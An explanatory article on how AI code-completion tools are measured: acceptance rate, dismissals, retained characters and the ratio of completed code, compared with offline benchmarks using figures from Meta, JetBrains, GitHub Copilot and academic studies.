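Companies evaluate completion in live products by counting characters across many suggestions. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) defines Meta's measure as the number of characters developers accepted from suggestions divided by the number they typed. This ratio rose from 9% to 17% when Meta's tool began to suggest several lines at once. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a similar ratio but divides by all characters written, including accepted ones. If a developer accepts 20 characters and types 80, Meta's ratio is 25% and the other is 20%, assuming Meta's count of typed characters excludes accepted ones.

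The ratio doesn't work for stored test cases because accepting one suggestion changes what the developer types next and which suggestions follow. For offline tests, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* therefore uses only the numerator, the number of characters completed.

These measures count every character that didn't come from a suggestion as a key press, which isn't accurate for repairs. In the eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues, participants typed an average of 131 characters per task, while 363 came from Copilot and 324 from copying and pasting. Character counts also count a silent error as a success. Accepting Suggestion 4 adds 33 characters to the total, however long the developer takes to find the extra slash.

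Keystroke measures can also miss real help, because they record no saving when someone uses a suggestion by typing it out character by character instead of pressing Tab. Of the 55 students Hutchison and colleagues observed, 34 did this at least once.

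## What developers do with suggestions in live editors

Companies that run completion tools can log what developers do with each suggestion and whether accepted code stays in the file. These logs can show whether developers want the suggestions that score well offline, although each live measure captures only part of what happened.

### Four live measures

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
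|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by shown suggestions | How much each suggestion helped, and whether the code survived |
| Explicit dismissals | Suggestions the developer actively closes, as a count per user or a share of those shown | Annoyance that a developer simply types through |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by completion divided by all characters written | Accepted code that the developer later deletes, and reading time |
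| Accepted and retained characters (ARC) | Accepted characters per user that the developer hasn't reverted after a set time | Bugs that nobody has noticed yet |

The acceptance rate depends on whether it includes suggestions that developers never see. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, from the editor maker JetBrains, reports that 31% of the company's generated suggestions are shown to developers, who accept 31% of those. As a share of all generated suggestions, the acceptance rate would be about 10%.

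The acceptance rate depends on how "accepted" is defined. In the student experiment by Hutchison and colleagues, pressing Tab and then editing the code straight away counted as a rejection. On average, each student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, accepted and then edited 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, typed out 1.3 by hand and ignored 36.3. The acceptance rate is about 25% under the researchers' definition and about 48% if every press of Tab counts as an acceptance.

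JetBrains and GitHub Copilot also define dismissals differently. JetBrains' cancel rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers cancel, including by pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. GitHub Copilot counts explicit dismissals per user and puts suggestions that the developer neither accepted nor dismissed in a separate "ignored" group. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, developers dismissed only about 2% of the grey text they saw, so this measure mostly captures strong objections.

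The other two measures count characters. If a developer accepts Suggestion 6, `return sum(values)`, and types the remaining 14 characters, completion has supplied 18 of the line's 32 characters. ARC rises by 18, and the ratio of completed code is 0.563. That ratio equals the suggestion's edit similarity, as it always does when a suggestion is a correct start that stops early.

Both measures score Suggestion 4 higher, because they count it as a success despite its silent rounding error. Copilot measures ARC 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance, too early to catch a bug that a developer finds the next day. ARC also rises when suggestions get longer, even if developers keep the same share of the code.

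### Acceptance rate and feeling productive

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested which of these measures best reflects how productive developers feel. They emailed 17,420 people who were using the free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 replies to about four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements on topics such as speed, frustration and concentration, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

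They also checked whether accepted code was still in the file after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. Code counted as "unchanged" if it matched the accepted suggestion exactly, and as "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the suggestion was at most 33%, roughly an edit similarity above 0.67. These measures resemble exact match and edit similarity, but they compare the suggestion with the developer's later version of it rather than with code written independently.

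| Measure for each user | Correlation with the productivity score |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of those shown | 0.24 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those shown | 0.23 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those shown | 0.21 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of those shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour of use | 0.16 |
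| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those accepted | 0.07 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those accepted | 0.06 |

The plain acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive developers feel, by a small margin. The first four rows all include acceptance, which probably accounts for most of their correlation. Once a developer has accepted a suggestion, whether the code then stays the same is almost unrelated to how productive they feel. The version that allows small edits correlates only very slightly better than the exact one in both comparisons.

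The researchers' explanation is that a rough template the developer can rework may be as useful as a perfect but obvious line, which is close to the original argument for edit similarity. The data fit this explanation but don't test it, since the survey asked about Copilot in general, not about particular suggestions.

A correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variation between users. Because it compares users of a single model, it shows that people who accept more suggestions feel somewhat more productive, but not that a model with a higher acceptance rate would make the same people more productive. Developers can also misjudge their own productivity. JetBrains' researchers cite a 2025 study in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

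Acceptance rate can also change without any improvement in the model. Among Copilot users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that a company could raise it by cutting each suggestion in half. If the editor offers `return sum(values)` and then ` / len(values)`, the developer presses Tab twice to complete one line, and the tool records two acceptances.

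### Scoring suggestions against the code left in the file

References can also come from live editors. For *Language Models for Code Completion*, Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024) built a free extension called Code4Me that showed suggestions from three small models in the editor's drop-down list. Thirty seconds after each suggestion, the extension recorded the line, with any edits the developer had made, as the reference. About 1,200 people used the extension between June 2022 and July 2023, producing more than 600,000 usable completions.

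The paper's main score is ROUGE-L, the indel ratio computed on tokens instead of characters. Suggestion 6 shares five tokens with the ten-token `average` reference, so it scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 10), or 0.667. The researchers also calculated exact match, edit similarity and BLEU, and published those results separately with their data.

The average score for all completions was mostly between 20 and 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the language and model. For accepted completions, it was between 50 and 80 in most languages. So developers tended to accept suggestions that resembled their final code. But part of the gap is automatic, because accepting a suggestion puts it into the file, where it becomes part of the reference 30 seconds later.

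Similarity and acceptance didn't always go together. Java and Python had similar ROUGE-L scores, but developers accepted more suggestions in Java. The researchers suspect that suggestions are more useful in Java because the language is wordier, while a Python programmer may finish typing a short line before the tool can suggest it.

The clearest evidence on exact match comes from 1,690 requests that the researchers examined by hand, each answered by all three models. In 605 cases, the developer did not accept an answer that exactly matched the code left in the file. Developers accepted 4.91% of suggestions overall. If that rate held in this sample, they accepted about 250 of the roughly 5,070 answers, less than half the number of exact matches they did not accept.

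Some developers may have taken the same code from another completion tool, since Code4Me ran alongside any others they had installed. Others may have finished typing before they noticed the list. All 605 suggestions score 1 under exact match, but they saved the developers no typing. A tool that shows one suggestion in grey text might do better, but some correct suggestions would still not be useful.

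Izadi and colleagues then ran the same models on stored files. The best model, InCoder, scored above 60 offline in its best language, but didn't exceed 40 in any language in live use. The finished files gave the models more context, and the offline tests never requested a completion in the middle of a word, as live use often did. Ziegler and colleagues cite a similar drop for a Microsoft menu tool, whose top-5 accuracy fell from 90% offline to 70% in use.

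The offline test put the three models in the right order. This gives some support for using offline scores to compare models, but three models is a very small sample, and InCoder had the advantage of being able to use the code after the cursor, which the other two could not.

Other studies have compared text-based scores with human judgements of whether a suggestion is worth accepting. Sun, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Complete It!*, had two models complete about 380 pieces of Python and about 380 of Java, and two of the researchers decided which completions they would accept:

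| Model and language | BLEU | Accepted by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, Java | 0.483 | 31.1% |
| CodeGen2, Java | 0.480 | 30.8% |
| CodeGen2, Python | 0.408 | 25.3% |
| StarCoder, Python | 0.394 | 22.5% |

The two columns rank the four sets in the same order. But the judges could see the reference, which would make their decisions agree more with the score. Also, most of the difference is between the two languages rather than the two models.

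*Mellum* (2025), which describes JetBrains' own completion model, also checked its automatic scores against suggestions that people had labelled for usefulness. One of those scores, the KK score, is the share of lines in a suggestion that closely match any line of the hidden code, regardless of order, with closeness based on normalised Levenshtein distance. JetBrains, which sells code completion, therefore still uses edit similarity, though only to decide whether two lines match.

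### When acceptance rises and the tool does less

JetBrains' main measure in live use is the ratio of completed code. Its paper *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports A/B tests of a filter, a small model that hides suggestions the developer seems unlikely to accept. The tests compared users who had the filter with users who didn't. The table shows the relative changes with the filter on. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

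| Language | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Python | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Kotlin | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |

The filter greatly improved acceptance rate, but the tool supplied a smaller share of the code in all three languages. None of these drops was statistically significant by itself, since each test had fewer than 300 users. In a larger test with about 3,500 Kotlin users, a second model blocked some requests before any code was generated. Acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, but the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%, a statistically significant drop.

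Sun and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. They trained a small model to predict how high a completion would score on BLEU or a similar measure, and blocked the 20% of requests with the lowest predictions. The acceptance rate of the remaining completions rose from 27.4% to 33.0%. However, accepted completions per 100 original requests fell from about 27 to about 26. Blocking one useful suggestion to avoid 19 useless ones is probably worthwhile, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't reflect the lost suggestion.

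JetBrains evaluates its suggestion filter offline without reference completions. Its researchers take logged suggestions that developers accepted or rejected, and count the characters in the accepted ones that the filter would have let through. This works because a filter only chooses among existing suggestions. The same method can't evaluate a new completion model, because its suggestions would be different and no developer has accepted or rejected them yet.

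Replaying logs can't fully predict live results, even for a filter. The model that blocks requests had a threshold meant to stop about 20% of them, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. Developers changed how they worked when they saw fewer suggestions, which gave the tool new opportunities to offer them.

### Copilot's offline tests and live results

GitHub Copilot's developers choose models with five offline benchmarks, and exact match, BLEU and edit similarity are not among them. One benchmark is the set of HumanEval gaps scored by unit tests. The other four use recorded or hand-picked editing situations:

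- Simulation Tests replay recorded sessions and compare the model's suggestion with ones that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad. If none matches, a large language model grades it. Some cases reward the model for avoiding an unwanted suggestion.
- Pseudo-Online Evaluation uses moments when a developer had accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. A language model grades the new suggestion, taking into account what happened last time.
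- Qualitative Must-Haves is a set of 19 cases that past models got wrong, also graded by a language model.
- Output View Kind doesn't grade anything. It counts how often the model suggests nothing and what kinds of edit it makes.

Matching a reference still has a small role in the Simulation Tests, as a first check before the grader.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares these benchmark results with live A/B results for the 20 candidate models whose tests finished. In the first phase, the candidates predicted edits near the cursor and further away, while a separate model handled completion. In the second phase, a single model handled both edits and completion. The table shows some of the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the candidates in the same order.

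| Offline score | Live measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, multi-line gaps | ARC after 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Unit tests, multi-line gaps | ARC after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, accept-to-reject ratio | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |

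Unit test results correlated only weakly with ARC. Models with higher totals on the Simulation Tests had more dismissals but barely more acceptances, probably because models that suggest more often do better on the test and also interrupt developers more. The best result is in the last row, where candidates that the grader preferred had fewer dismissals in both phases.

None of these correlations was significant after the researchers corrected for testing many pairs. Each phase had only 8 to 10 usable experiments. With ten, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.65 to be significant even in a single test, so a real but moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

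There are other reasons to read the table cautiously. The first-phase candidates didn't generate the completions, so a completion test was unlikely to predict their effect on ARC. Editor settings also changed between experiments. Candidates usually reached a live test only after doing well offline, which excludes the weak models and makes any correlation harder to see.

The final model's offline and live results are easy to misread because they have different baselines. Offline, it passed 82.3% of the multi-line tests, up from 75.9% for the earlier model it was developed from. In a live test without changes to the editor, ARC after 30 seconds was 13.27% lower than with the earlier model and a separate completion model working together. In another live test, which also included four changes to the editor, ARC fell by 3.25%, which could be chance.

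This evidence concerns unit tests and language-model graders, so it applies to exact match and edit similarity only by analogy. Passing unit tests predicts retained code only loosely, so matching a reference can't be assumed to predict it well. Edit similarity might still predict ARC better than unit tests do, because it and ARC both count characters. Testing that would mean scoring the same candidates with edit similarity and comparing the scores with the results of the same live experiments.

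### What a hidden line can't test

In an editor, the best response is often to suggest nothing, whereas a hidden-line test always has a correct answer and requires the model to respond. Copilot's final model suggested no edit in 47.1% of the situations in one offline benchmark. Exact match and MRR would both score each of these cases 0.

Some completions fail because no code is needed or because the programmer's intent is unclear. Izadi and colleagues labelled 240 failures as requests the tool should never have sent, for instance because the code on both sides of the cursor was already correct. Sun and colleagues cut 383 Java functions at random points, asked Copilot to continue them, and judged 200 of the completions unhelpful. In 155 of those cases, the code gave too little indication of what the programmer intended. A hidden-line test counts both kinds of failure as the model's mistakes,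 and it gives a wrong guess the same score as no suggestion.

Pseudo-Online Evaluation measures how often a new model makes no suggestion where developers had rejected one, and how often it makes none where they had accepted one. A good model should have a high rate in the first case and a low rate in the second.

Delay doesn't affect scores on a stored test either, but it can change how many suggestions developers accept. Copilot speeds up its model by guessing the start of the answer and letting the model check the guess. In one A/B test, Copilot's developers went back to an older kind of guess that fitted the new model less well. The model was the same, but suggestions took 11.4% longer to appear and users accepted 7.9% fewer of them. Exact match would have shown little or no difference. However, when Copilot's developers removed a deliberate 0.2-second pause before showing stored suggestions,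 the average delay fell by 8.9% but acceptances didn't change significantly.

Another experiment stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that developers had ignored. Previously, if a developer ignored a piece of grey text and moved the cursor, the same suggestion could come back as an edit to existing code. This reduced dismissals by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances or ARC, and again the model hadn't changed. A hidden-line test can't measure this effect because it scores each suggestion once, as if the developer had never seen it before.

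Finally, a hidden-line test assumes that the code around the gap is correct and finished. In an example from the Copilot developers, a file defines a class `Penguin`, and the programmer has typed `Fa` to start a new class. A completion model can only continue from those letters, so it suggests `FastingPenguin`. The newer model replaces them with `Fish`, because the code further down uses fish. In a hidden-line test, the letters before the gap come from the finished file, so correcting them is never the right answer.

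Scores based on predicting a single hidden line also miss edits elsewhere, such as updating every use of a renamed variable. Scores for rewritten windows of code cover some of these edits. Even ordinary completion often requires edits outside the gap. In about 21% of the requests that Izadi and colleagues examined, the correct result required changing existing code after the cursor on the same line.
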